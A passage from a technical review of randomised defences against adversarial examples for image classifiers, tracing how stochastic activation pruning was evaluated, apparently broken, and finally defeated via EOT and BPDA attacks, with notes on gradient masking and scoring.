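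SAP-100 lowered the clean accuracy of Dhillon and colleagues' ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 83.3%. This is a noticeable drop for a method whose main appeal is that it leaves a trained network intact. The drop was much smaller, from 75.0% to 74.1%, for a network that had already had adversarial training. They also tried SAP-100 on networks trained to play six Atari games. With no attacker present, scores fell in all six, by between 4.5% and 66%.

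Sharma applied SAP more cautiously, adding it only after the last two convolutional layers of a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original 86.1% at all three settings tested. Under FGSM, networks with $r$ at 100% and 150% of the layer's width averaged about 28% accuracy, compared with 16% for the unpruned network. With $r$ at 50%, accuracy was only 9%, so more randomness evidently does not always improve robustness.

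SAP appealed to Sharma because it requires less training. Producing 100 networks from different starting weights takes 100 training runs, whereas SAP produces as many variants as the defender wants from a single trained network. These variants all share the same weights, though, so they may resemble each other more than separately trained networks do. Sharma suggests combining the two methods.

### Averaging over many passes

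A single pass through an SAP network gives a noisy answer, so Dhillon and colleagues averaged over several passes when they tested the method. Averaging 100 independent passes cuts the random spread in the output to a tenth of that for one pass, but takes 100 times as much computation.

As the number of passes grows, the averaged output settles on a fixed function. This function need not be the original network. If it were, averaging would undo the pruning. With dropout, the average does come close to the full network with scaled-down weights. Srivastava and colleagues found that on handwritten digits, averaging about 50 thinned networks gave the same error rate as one pass through that scaled network. *An empirical analysis of dropout* (2013) used ReLU networks small enough to run every possible thinned version, and found that the single scaled pass came very close to the true average.

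SAP does not seem to recover the original network's accuracy in this way. Its 83.3% clean accuracy, measured on averaged outputs, is still 6.5 percentage points below the original. Extra passes would remove random error but not the shift that the non-linear layers introduce, so that shift is the more likely cause of most of the gap. Unlike the dropout networks, the SAP network had also not learned to work with missing units.

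Anyone who tests SAP needs to reproduce the procedure exactly. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* (2020) reports that a well-known attack on SAP used a flawed re-implementation, which weakened the defence.

### The alternatives that failed

None of the other random changes that Dhillon and colleagues made to their ResNet-20 worked as well as SAP. The table gives the results for each of them and for one non-random change.

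| Change to the network | Result |
|---|---|
| Add Gaussian noise to each weight | Close to the original network; accuracy under attack fell as the noise grew |
| Multiply each weight by a random factor averaging 1 | Close to the original; no added robustness |
| Keep only the largest weights (not random) | Close to the original with light pruning; clean accuracy fell quickly with heavy pruning |
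| Prune weights at random using SAP's formula | At best marginally better against very small perturbations |
| Add Gaussian noise to each activation | Accuracy fell quickly as the noise or the perturbation grew |
| Multiply each activation by a random factor averaging 1 | Close to the original; no added robustness |

These results apply to noise added after training. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* (2019) describes a defence by Liu and colleagues that adds Gaussian noise before each convolutional layer during both training and use, so that the network can learn to tolerate it. Dhillon and colleagues did not test that approach in their experiments with noise.

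The last row of the table is the most puzzling, because SAP and the alternative both multiply each activation by a random factor averaging 1. SAP's factor is either zero or $1/k_j$, while the alternative draws its factor from a normal distribution. That difference hardly matters in training. Srivastava and colleagues compared ordinary dropout with a normally distributed version that had the same mean and variance, and the error rates on CIFAR-10 were 12.6% and 12.5% respectively.

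SAP's random factors vary more for small activations than for large ones, whereas the bell-curve factors have the same standard deviation for every activation. In the four-activation example with $r=4$, SAP's standard deviation is 39% of the original value for the largest activation and 138% for the smallest. Perhaps attacks work by building up many small activations, and SAP disrupts them by randomising those activations most. Dhillon and colleagues had a similar idea when they tried pruning the weights, hoping to stop a perturbation from spreading through the network, but this didn't help.

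Of the alternatives Dhillon and colleagues tested, random weight pruning was the most similar in form to SAP, since it uses the same formula for the probabilities and the scaling. But its probabilities are the same for every image because the weights are, whereas SAP's depend on the input. To get an exact gradient for SAP, an attacker has to differentiate through the scaling factors as well as the network. SAP may have done better than the alternatives because this makes its gradients harder to compute and use, which would be gradient masking and not real robustness. Dhillon and colleagues built all their attacks from gradients, so their comparison can't show whether SAP's advantage came from gradient masking or real robustness.

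## How is a random defence attacked and measured?

To tell gradient masking from real robustness, a tester needs an attack that accounts for the defence's randomness and a way to score a classifier whose output may vary between runs on the same input.

### Averaging over draws

PGD follows the gradient of the loss, but with a random defence, backpropagation gives the gradient for only one draw of the randomness. The next draw has a different gradient, which may point the opposite way. A white-box attacker wants to raise the average loss over all draws, and following the gradient from a single draw may not do that.

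Take a defence with two equally likely draws, A and B, and consider just two of the image's pixel values:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient under draw A | 3 | −1 |
| Gradient under draw B | −1 | 2 |
| Average gradient | 1 | 0.5 |

Raising both pixel values raises the average loss. But an attacker who uses the gradient signs from draw A raises pixel 1 and lowers pixel 2. With a step size of 0.01, this raises the average loss by about 0.005. A step using draw B does the reverse, lowering the average loss by 0.005 and restoring the image, so on average the attack does not raise the loss. An attacker who averages the two gradients before taking signs raises both pixel values every time, which increases the average loss by 0.015 per step.

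Expectation over transformation (EOT) does this averaging. If $r$ stands for one draw and $f_r$ for the classifier it produces, then

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(f_r(x), y)\right] = \mathbb{E}_r\left[\nabla_x L(f_r(x), y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x), y).$$

The attacker runs the defence $n$ times on the current image, averages the $n$ gradients, takes one PGD step, and repeats with new draws.

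Real defences have too many possible draws to list, so the average gradient is only an estimate. Its standard error is the standard deviation of a single draw's gradient divided by $\sqrt{n}$, so halving the error takes four times as many draws. Pixel 1's gradient has a standard deviation of 2, so the standard error is 0.63 with ten draws and 0.2 with a hundred. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, and a single draw gives the wrong sign half the time for each pixel. With ten draws, the chance of a wrong sign falls to 5% for pixel 1 and 17% for pixel 2, and with twenty it falls to 0.6% and 6%. Pixel 2 needs more draws because its average gradient is smaller relative to its spread.

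Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough for their attack on stochastic activation pruning. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) used a hundred against a more heavily randomised defence.

The attack needs new random draws at each step. Cihang Xie and colleagues proposed a defence that randomly resizes each image and pads it with zeros. They tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns and left 32.8% accuracy on images that the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues concluded that this attack had overfitted to the fixed patterns. Using EOT with new draws, they cut the accuracy to 0.0%.

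An attack's success also depends on what the attacker averages. Mixup Inference, a defence that blends each input with other randomly chosen images, kept about 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attack that averaged the final perturbations from several separate PGD runs. Averaging the results of failed runs does not make up for the bad gradients used in each one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) instead backpropagated through the blending, with newly chosen images at every step. Accuracy fell to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% of the same network without the defence.

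Even a correct use of EOT can be too weak. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) tested a defence that applies random image transformations and averages the resulting probabilities. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, its accuracy was 89.0% on clean images and 70.8% under standard EOT with a budget of 16/255. Sitawarin and colleagues then changed the attack to average the network's raw class scores across draws before computing the loss, which they set to the gap between the highest wrong-class score and the right class's score. They also gave more weight to gradients that pass through skip connections, which carry signals past some of the network's layers, and added momentum, so that each step builds on earlier ones. Together, these changes reduced the defence's accuracy to 6.3%.

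Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to gradient variance, since the strongest versions of the attack had the least noisy gradients. Their attack still needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, whereas ten steps of PGD usually come close to the best known attack on a fixed network. On CIFAR-10, the improvement over standard EOT was much smaller, with accuracy under attack falling from 33.8% to 29.9%.

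### When ordinary PGD is enough

Attackers do not always need EOT. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) first attacked a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. With 50 gradient computations per image, PGD fooled the defence on every image, both with ten steps of five random rotations each and with fifty steps of one rotation each, which does not use EOT.

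They then reran published EOT attacks on five defences with EOT switched off, adjusting only settings such as the number and size of the steps:

| Defence | Gradients per image, with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients per image, without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues' input transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Xie and colleagues' resizing and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
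| Stochastic activation pruning | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Roth and colleagues' noise-based detector | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

One of these defences, k-winners-take-all, is deterministic and keeps only the largest activations in each layer. Its attackers averaged gradients over noise they added themselves, to smooth out the defence's sudden jumps. The result for stochastic activation pruning also needs caution, because Gao and colleagues reused Athalye and colleagues' code, which may include the flaw described in the 2020 erratum.

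Gao and colleagues attribute their results to averaging across steps. Suppose a single draw gives the right sign for some pixel value 60% of the time. Over 100 small steps, that value moves in the right direction about 60 times and the wrong one about 40 times, for a net gain of about 20 steps. Ordinary PGD can therefore work despite moderate randomness if it takes many small steps.

Using the gradient from one draw at a time doesn't work when its usual sign differs from the sign of the average. If a pixel's gradient is +10 on 30% of draws and −1 on the other 70%, its average is +2.3, but the attacker will usually move the pixel the wrong way. EOT avoids this by averaging the gradients before taking the sign.

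EOT did help in Gao and colleagues' tests on defences with more randomness. Against one that added strong Gaussian noise to ImageNet pictures, they tried to make the classifier give a particular wrong label. Using 1,000 gradient computations per image, the attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each. They advise attackers to tune ordinary PGD before trying more elaborate attacks; if PGD breaks the defence, the randomness added little protection.

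### Layers without a usable gradient

Some defences include a step that has no useful gradient, random or otherwise. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel value almost never changes the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues devised backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) for such cases. It works as follows:

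1. Run the image through the real defence, including the rounding, and compute the loss.
2. Backpropagate from the loss to the rounded image in the usual way.
3. At the rounding step, use the gradient of a smooth stand-in. Rounding changes little, so the stand-in here can be a function that returns its input unchanged, and the gradient passes straight through.
4. Use the result for a PGD step on the original image, then return to step 1.

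A pixel value of 0.43 rounds to 0.4. If a higher rounded value would increase the loss, BPDA raises the original value. The rounded value stays at 0.4 until the original passes 0.45, which is within a budget of 8/255, and then jumps to 0.5. The attacker must keep the real defence in the forward pass, because Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in in both passes was much less effective, and sometimes completely ineffective.

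BPDA doesn't account for randomness on its own. ME-Net, a defence that discards pixels at random and reconstructs the image, kept 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with BPDA alone. When they also averaged over 40 random choices of pixels at each step, accuracy fell to 15%.

A poor approximation of a transformation's gradient can make the attack much weaker. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies several randomly chosen image transformations in a random order. Its designers tested it with BPDA, training a small neural network to approximate each transformation. Sitawarin and colleagues built a version of BaRT using only transformations with exact gradients, to compare the methods directly. The defence's accuracy was 65% under BPDA with the trained networks, 41% when the attack passed the gradient through unchanged, and 26% when it used exact gradients.

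One problem was that each pixel in an imitation network's output could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 places away, while cropping can move a pixel much farther in an image 224 pixels wide. Errors also build up when the gradient passes through several poor imitations in a row. An attacker should therefore use exact gradients wherever they exist. *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* also warns that BPDA often weakens an attack unless the attacker applies it very carefully, although it helped in that case.

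### Signs of gradient masking

Some test results suggest that an attack has stalled and that the defence still has adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues list several such results and report that every gradient-masking defence they know of shows at least one of them.

One such sign is that transferred examples succeed more often than a direct attack. A white-box attacker can always make examples on another network and submit them, so a direct attack that does worse has missed examples that exist. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* found that the direct attack had trouble converging, while examples made on a modified version of the defence, which averaged its parts, worked better when transferred to the real one. If transferred examples do worse than the direct attack, that proves little about the defence. Tramèr and colleagues say that even the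 best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so a weak defence may still resist them.

Varying the number of steps is another useful check. If one step of FGSM beats many steps of PGD, PGD has probably become stuck. If accuracy stops falling as the number of steps grows, the attack may have found nearly all the adversarial examples there are, or it may be moving around without making progress. Tramèr and colleagues saw accuracy level off misleadingly when they attacked an ensemble of networks trained to differ from one another, whose designers had reported 48% accuracy at a budget of 0.01. A larger step size cut this to 26%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%, after which more steps made no difference. Repeating the attack from new random starts cut it to 7%, and an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and works back towards the original cut it to 0%.

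Accuracy should also fall to about the level of guessing when the budget is large enough. At a budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can score above 10% on ten equally common classes. The designers of a defence based on error-correcting codes reported nearly 40% accuracy at this budget and took the steady fall in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues took the 40% figure as evidence of gradient masking. They removed some numerically unstable operations from the attack's path, made several other improvements, and cut accuracy at a budget of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 5%.

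Random classifiers complicate this check a little, because they sometimes give the right answer by luck. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a random classifier of handwritten digits, and each of their adversarial examples fooled it only 90% of the time. When they fixed its random seed, the attack succeeded on every image, so the classifier's randomness had caused the other 10% of attempts to fail.

### What to count

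Sharad, Truong and colleagues (2018) explain in *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* that an adversarial example succeeds against a random classifier only with some probability. Let $p_i$ be the probability that the defence correctly labels the adversarial version of image $i$ on a fresh draw. There are several ways to combine these probabilities into one figure for a test set.

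Expected accuracy per draw is the average of the $p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability that a single draw classifies image $i$ correctly. It suits a system that answers each input once, using one draw. If the system combines many draws before answering, the tester should score the combined answer. For a majority vote over a very large number of draws, an image counts as correctly classified if the true label is the most common answer. If an attacker can try $N$ times, the tester should use the average of $p_i^N$, since Lucas and colleagues give $p_i^N$ as the probability of $N$ correct answers in a row.

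Athalye and colleagues also used a rule that strongly favours the defence, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. An image then counts as correctly classified with probability $1-(1-p_i)^{10}$. Even under this rule, Xie and colleagues' defence had an accuracy of 0.0%.

These measures can give completely different results for the same defence. In the table, we assume that all the wrong answers for an image are the same label.

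| How the defence behaves under attack | Per draw | Majority of many draws | Right in all of ten tries | Right at least once in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on 60% of images, always wrong on the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Right 60% of the time on every image | 60% | 100% | 0.6% | 99.99% |
| Right 40% of the time on every image | 40% | 0% | 0.01% | 99.4% |

A published accuracy is hard to interpret without the scoring rule. Sharad and colleagues averaged accuracy over 200 runs and gave the attacker credit for only one submission per original image. Gao and colleagues took a majority vote over 500 predictions in their main experiments. The attack should also suit the measure. Sitawarin and colleagues note that an attacker who needs only one success in several tries would want a very different attack from EOT, because the average would matter much less.

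### Lucky draws

Against a fixed classifier, a tester can run PGD from many random starting points and keep any image that fools the classifier. If the classifier is random, the tester can mistake a chance error for a successful attack. Suppose a defence classifies an image correctly 90% of the time, and the attacker's perturbations have no effect. If the tester runs the attack twenty times and checks each result once, there is an 88% chance that at least one check will give a wrong answer. The tester would then record a successful attack, although the chosen image fools the defence only 10% of the time.

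Checking each candidate several times reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Suppose twenty candidates each fool the defence half the time, and the tester tries each one on ten draws. On average, the candidate with the best score will appear to succeed about 79% of the time, because the tester picked it for its good results. This is why Tramèr and colleagues warn that choosing among repeated attacks needs care.

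The remedy is to use one set of random draws to choose the most promising candidate for each image, then score the chosen candidates using only fresh draws. Sitawarin and colleagues scored each finished example on ten new random seeds and reported the average with a 95% confidence interval.

### How standards have changed

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradients that were hard to use. They urged designers to state exactly what the attacker is assumed to know, make claims that others can test, and attack the finished defence with methods designed for it. They also advised against limiting the attacker's computing time, because slowing an attack does not make a defence more robust.

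By 2020, nearly all evaluations of new defences included some form of adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen defences they selected, using only known techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that worked on an earlier defence without properly adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks could not be automated, because each defence needed its own analysis.

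Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack as a minimum test that needs no tuning. Their version for random defences averages 20 gradients at each step of Auto-PGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. They also adapted Square Attack, which uses no gradients, to accept a change only if it helps on average over 20 runs of the defence. They left out FAB, which looks for the smallest change that fools the classifier, because its examples lie so close to the boundary between two labels that a new random draw in the defence can easily make them fail.

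Croce and Hein tested nine combinations of random defence and budget. Accuracy was lower than the designers had reported in all nine, and by more than ten percentage points in seven. For ME-Net with adversarial training, the designers reported 52.8%, while Croce and Hein measured 26.3%. For each image, they chose the attack that did better on average over five runs. If they also used those runs to compute the final score, as their description suggests, a few random draws that happened to favour the attack may have lowered the measured accuracy slightly.

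AutoAttack can also greatly overestimate the robustness of a random defence. AutoAttack's version for random defences left Sitawarin and colleagues' Imagenette defence with 88.6% accuracy, almost the same as on clean images, while their own attack reduced it to 6.3%. They attribute this partly to AutoAttack's component attacks, which usually stop at the first wrong answer. Stopping there saves time on a fixed classifier, but a random classifier may give a wrong answer by chance, so the attacker should keep raising the average loss. A high AutoAttack score, such as the 76% reported for DIGN, is therefore weak evidence that a random defence is robust.

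Public leaderboards have done little to settle such cases. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that earlier robustness leaderboards barred defences that used randomness or steps without gradients, because such defences were hard to evaluate. The AttackBench project, from *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), instead ranks attack programs by how reliably they find small adversarial perturbations within a limited number of queries.

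More recent work also calls for adaptive attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) chose a suitable attack for each of the language-model defences it tested and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had reported almost no successful attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) lists non-adaptive tests and selectively chosen assumptions about the attacker among the field's recurring faults. It adds that defenders have a heavier burden of proof, because they must show that a defence withstands many kinds of attack, while an attacker needs only one success under favourable conditions.

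Researchers are also testing whether adaptive attacks need a human expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) has language models write attacks on published defences. Each attack must produce 1,000 altered images within the budget, and the benchmark records each defence's remaining accuracy. Returning the images unchanged leaves an average accuracy of 85.8%, so a lower average reflects progress by the model that wrote the attacks.

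## Did stochastic activation pruning survive attack?

SAP did not survive attack. The researchers who first reported breaking it had attacked a faulty copy, but two years later one of them and SAP's lead designer attacked a correct version and reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

### The designers' own attacks

Dhillon and colleagues first attacked their ResNet-20 without SAP. FGSM cut its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 89.8% to 66.3% when it could change each pixel value by up to one level out of 255, and to 56.4% when it could change each by up to two.

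The FGSM attack on SAP used a gradient averaged over 100 draws. Averaging over more draws made the attack stronger, but even with 1,000 draws the SAP network stayed more accurate than the plain one at budgets of one and two levels. For a batch of 512 images on eight graphics processors, each gradient took about 20 seconds, so 1,000 draws took about six hours.

They also tried an iterative attack that moved each colour value by one level per step, for as many steps as the budget had levels. Against SAP, the attack averaged only ten draws at each step. The table gives the remaining accuracy.

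| Budget (levels out of 255) | Plain network | SAP, attacked directly | SAP, under examples made on the plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

At four levels, SAP seemed to raise accuracy from 31.0% to 76.7%. But examples made on the plain network, with no allowance for SAP, reduced SAP's accuracy to 50.8%, so its robust accuracy was at most that. The direct attack on SAP was less effective, which was a sign of gradient masking. Dhillon and colleagues noticed the gap and attributed it to iterative attacks on SAP being noisier and needing more computation, but still concluded that SAP protects networks.

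Their iterative attack also gave the noise little chance to cancel out. It took four steps of one level each, so a colour value could reach the four-level limit only if every step went in the same direction.

Even 50.8% is well above the plain network's 31.0%. But the attacker made those examples for the plain network, so the comparison shows how well they transfer to SAP, not how well SAP resists examples made to attack it.

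### Adversarial training and Atari

Dhillon and colleagues also added SAP to a ResNet-20 trained on 80% clean images and 20% adversarial images made with a budget of two levels. Without SAP, this network was 67.5% accurate under FGSM at four levels. Adding SAP made little difference at small budgets, but it raised accuracy by 7.8 percentage points at 16 levels and 7.9 at 32. They concluded that SAP and adversarial training have "additive benefits".

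Those gains are weak evidence because they come from a one-step attack. The budgets are also two and four times the usual eight levels, and far above the two levels used in training. At such budgets, SAP could easily make a few points' difference under FGSM by corrupting the gradient that the attack uses.

SAP also appeared to help agents trained to play Atari games when an attacker altered the screen images they received. Agents with SAP scored higher under attack in 18 of the 19 combinations of game and budget that Dhillon and colleagues report. The gains ranged from 7.4% to 3,426%, with the largest in Bowling. The paper gives only percentage changes, which can be enormous when the unpruned agent's score under attack is close to zero. The later attacks on SAP covered only image classifiers, so they do not show how much of this benefit was real.

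### The 2018 break

Athalye and colleagues attacked SAP within months of its publication. Using PGD with ten draws per step, they reported 9% accuracy at a budget of 0.015 (about four pixel levels), compared with the 76.7% SAP's designers had found. At 0.031 they reported 0%, and accuracy stayed below 10% even when they counted one right answer in ten tries as correct.

The attackers first had to fix a numerical problem. SAP divides by the keep probability, which is close to zero for very small activations, and this made the gradients explode.

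Athalye and colleagues wrote that SAP's designers had tested it only against single-step attacks, although the SAP paper reports the iterative attack above. Athalye and colleagues were right that the designers' tests were too weak, but their own test had a different fault.

Another team tested SAP in 2019 with ordinary PGD. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* reports that, averaged over several attack strengths, 29.4% of adversarial examples failed to fool a network with SAP, compared with 29.2% for the same network without it, so SAP added almost no protection. But the experiment applied SAP only between two layers near the end of the network, and the gradient barely varied from one random draw to the next. Dhillon and colleagues had pruned after every ReLU layer, which creates much more noise.

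The same 2019 paper points out a weakness in defences such as dropout and Gaussian noise. All their random variants come from one fixed network, which an attacker can use as a substitute for the defence. SAP has the same weakness.

### The erratum

In 2020, Guneet Dhillon, SAP's lead designer, and Nicholas Carlini, who had written the copy of SAP used in the 2018 attack, published *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*. The original SAP averaged the network's output over many passes before choosing a label, but the copy used a single pass, a mistake for which Carlini took sole responsibility. Single passes are less accurate, so he had to double the number of draws in each layer to match SAP's reported clean accuracy of about 83%.

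That made the copy much less random. In the earlier four-activation example, doubling the draws from four to eight reduces the total variance from 9.9 to 2.4. The erratum acknowledges that needing a different setting was a clue that the copy was wrong. Dhillon and Carlini found the cause only because both teams had released their code.

They corrected the number of draws, averaged the output over 100 passes and ran the old attack again. This time SAP kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. When they tried to force a particular wrong label, the attack succeeded less than half the time at a perturbation budget of 0.031, even after more than 10,000 steps.

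Dhillon and Carlini then looked for gradient masking. They made adversarial examples on the unpruned network and submitted them to SAP, which gave the chosen wrong label 70% of the time. Again, an attack made without accounting for the defence worked better than one that used the defence's own gradients.

The plain network's gradients were evidently more useful, so the attack used them through BPDA. At each step, the attacker runs the image forwards through the network with pruning switched on, then computes the gradient backwards as if there were no pruning. This cut SAP's accuracy to 0.1% at a budget of 0.031, with about ten of the 10,000 test images still classified correctly.

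### Why the plain network's gradient worked

The erratum explains briefly that SAP adds randomness to a trained network, so the resulting network behaves much like the original but is harder to attack by following gradients. SAP's formula allows a more exact explanation.

SAP's scaling keeps the average output of each activation $h_j$ equal to $h_j$, so the slope of that average with respect to $h_j$ is exactly 1, as it is in a layer without pruning. For a single layer, leaving SAP out of the backward pass therefore gives the correct gradient of the average output, without any noise.

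Backpropagating through SAP gives a different answer. Raising an activation changes its output in two ways: SAP becomes more likely to keep it, and divides it by a larger number when it does. Backpropagation treats the outcome of the draw as fixed, so it includes the larger divisor but leaves out the better chance of survival. With $k_j$ as the keep probability, the gradient averaged over all draws is

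$$1 - \frac{h_j}{k_j}\,\frac{\partial k_j}{\partial h_j},$$

which is less than 1. The table shows the result for the same four-activation layer, counting only each activation's effect on its own output.

| Activation | True slope | Average gradient, four draws per layer | Average gradient, eight draws per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
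| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

Running the defence more often cannot correct this, because every run leaves out the same effect. Averaging gradients gives the gradient of the average loss only when the input does not affect the odds of each draw, and in SAP the input does affect them. The attacker underestimates the influence of small activations most. The column for eight draws shows Carlini's mistaken setting, where the gradients are less noisy and more accurate. This helps explain why the 2018 attack worked on the copy but not on the original.

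An attacker could avoid the bias by treating the divisor as a constant too. The gradient would then average 1, but each run would give either zero or $1/k_j$. That second value is 2.9 for the smallest activation in the example and about 1,000 for one that SAP keeps once in a thousand runs. With many layers, this noise would be hard to average out.

The slope of 1 is exact only for each layer taken alone, because ReLU shifts the averages that later layers receive. The gradient computed without pruning is therefore an approximation for the whole network, but evidently a good one. The forward pass still includes the pruning, so each step also reflects the pruning's effect.

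This may explain why SAP seemed to work when other kinds of randomness did not, a question Dhillon and colleagues left open. In the random alternatives they tested, the probabilities of each draw are the same for every image, so averaging the gradients gives the attacker the right direction. SAP's probabilities depend on the image. If their attack backpropagated through SAP's divisors in the usual way, its gradient was biased when attacking SAP but not when attacking any of the alternatives.

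### SAP on an adversarially trained network

The 0.1% figure shows that SAP added practically no robustness to a network with ordinary training, which has almost none of its own. An adversarially trained network has some robustness, which SAP should not remove, so we shouldn't expect accuracy to fall to 0.1% there. SAP helps such a network only if the combination is more accurate under attack than the adversarially trained network alone.

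Neither Athalye and colleagues nor the erratum gives figures for SAP combined with adversarial training. The only evidence that the combination helps is the gain of nearly eight points under FGSM. Testing this would mean running many steps of PGD on the combination, pruning in the forward pass but not the backward pass, and comparing the result with PGD on the adversarially trained network alone. The successful attack relied on the pruned network behaving like the unpruned one. That should still hold here, since SAP lowered this network's clean accuracy by less than one point, so most of the gain would probably disappear.

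Two other defences that Athalye and colleagues broke support the same conclusion. One of them, PixelDefend, uses a model of typical images to clean up each picture before classification. Adding it to Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network gave no extra robustness.

Thermometer encoding replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy at 0.031. Athalye and colleagues cut that to 30%, below the 47% for Mądry and colleagues' network without the encoding. They explain that the designers had trained the network against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a strong one. Dhillon and colleagues avoided this problem by adding SAP only after training. The problem could affect any defence that keeps its randomness on during adversarial training, because the noise that hinders an attacker also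 weakens the examples the network learns from.

### Later defences that mask activations

Panousis, Chatzis and Theodoridis (2021), in *Stochastic Local Winner-Takes-All Networks Enable Profound Adversarial Robustness*, trained networks with random masking from the start. They replaced ReLU with small groups of units. In each group, one randomly chosen unit passes on its value and the others output zero. Units with higher values are more likely to be chosen. In a group with values 2 and 1, the unit with value 2 is chosen 73% of the time.

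They combined this with PGD adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and reported unusually strong results against perturbations of up to 8/255. The table compares their largest network with a ReLU network of the same design.

| Test | ReLU network | Random winners |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.4% | 92.3% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 55.8% | 84.3% |
| AutoAttack, standard version | not reported | 82.6% |
| Auto-PGD, gradients averaged over 20 draws | not reported | 79.0% |

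The last row gives the lower of two results with different loss functions. That result and the AutoAttack figure are both well above the best fixed network on RobustBench, which scores 73.7%. Panousis and colleagues did average over draws, and they took the small fall in accuracy to confirm that the robustness was real.

SAP's history gives several reasons for doubt. A unit's odds of winning depend on the input, as its odds of survival do in SAP. If the attack holds the sampled winners fixed, it misses how a perturbation changes those odds, whether it averages over 20 draws or 2,000. For example, in the group with values 2 and 1, the first unit's average output has a slope of 1.12 with respect to its own value, but the averaged gradient would be only 0.73.

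The high clean accuracy is also suspicious, because adversarial training usually lowers it considerably, as it did for the ReLU network. A network that keeps 92.3% may have trained on weak adversarial examples, since the attack used in training had to follow the same random gradients.

Panousis and colleagues report neither of the tests that exposed SAP's weakness, which were transferring adversarial examples from another network and attacking through a version with the randomness removed. Both would be easy to try. The randomness could be removed by always letting the largest unit win, or by passing on every unit's value multiplied by its chance of winning. AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack does not replace these tests, because the standard version judges each change from a single run. Until someone runs stronger tests, 79.0% is best read as an upper bound that is probably far too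 high.

HyCAS, a more recent defence, was tested less rigorously. Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*. It scales a network's internal features with random masks whose values lie between 0 and 1. It also uses random filters and layers that limit how much a small input change can affect the output. On CIFAR-10, it reached 70.1% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, of which the random masks added the last 3.4 points. On a set of chest X-rays, it kept 86.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 74.2% for ordinary adversarial training.

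The attacks on HyCAS did not average over random draws. Dhar and colleagues drew one set of masks and filters, held it fixed while making the adversarial examples, and then tested those examples on a fresh draw. They argue that this keeps the gradients well defined, and that the robustness therefore does not come from gradient masking. But the attacker in this test optimises against a network that the defence will almost certainly not use. Cihang Xie and colleagues' resizing defence looked robust for a similar reason until attackers used new draws at every step. Dhar and colleagues themselves note that attackers have often beaten earlier noise-based defences by averaging over the noise.

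HyCAS has a mathematical guarantee that doesn't depend on how strong an attack is. The guarantee covers perturbations up to a given Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) and applies to predictions that combine many random runs. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The comparable version of HyCAS guarantees 23.4% accuracy at a length of 1.5, so its guaranteed accuracy at 1.74 cannot be higher. The rest of the 70.1% depends on results from an attack that used only one random draw per example.

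## Do networks trained from different random starts fail on different inputs?

Networks trained from different random starts fail on partly different inputs, so an adversarial example made on one often doesn't fool another. But they also share many weaknesses, which an attacker can find by targeting several networks at once. Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) failed because all its variants come from one trained network, which an attacker could attack in place of the variants. Separately trained networks have no such common source, which is the main argument for building a defence from them.

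### Different weights, different mistakes

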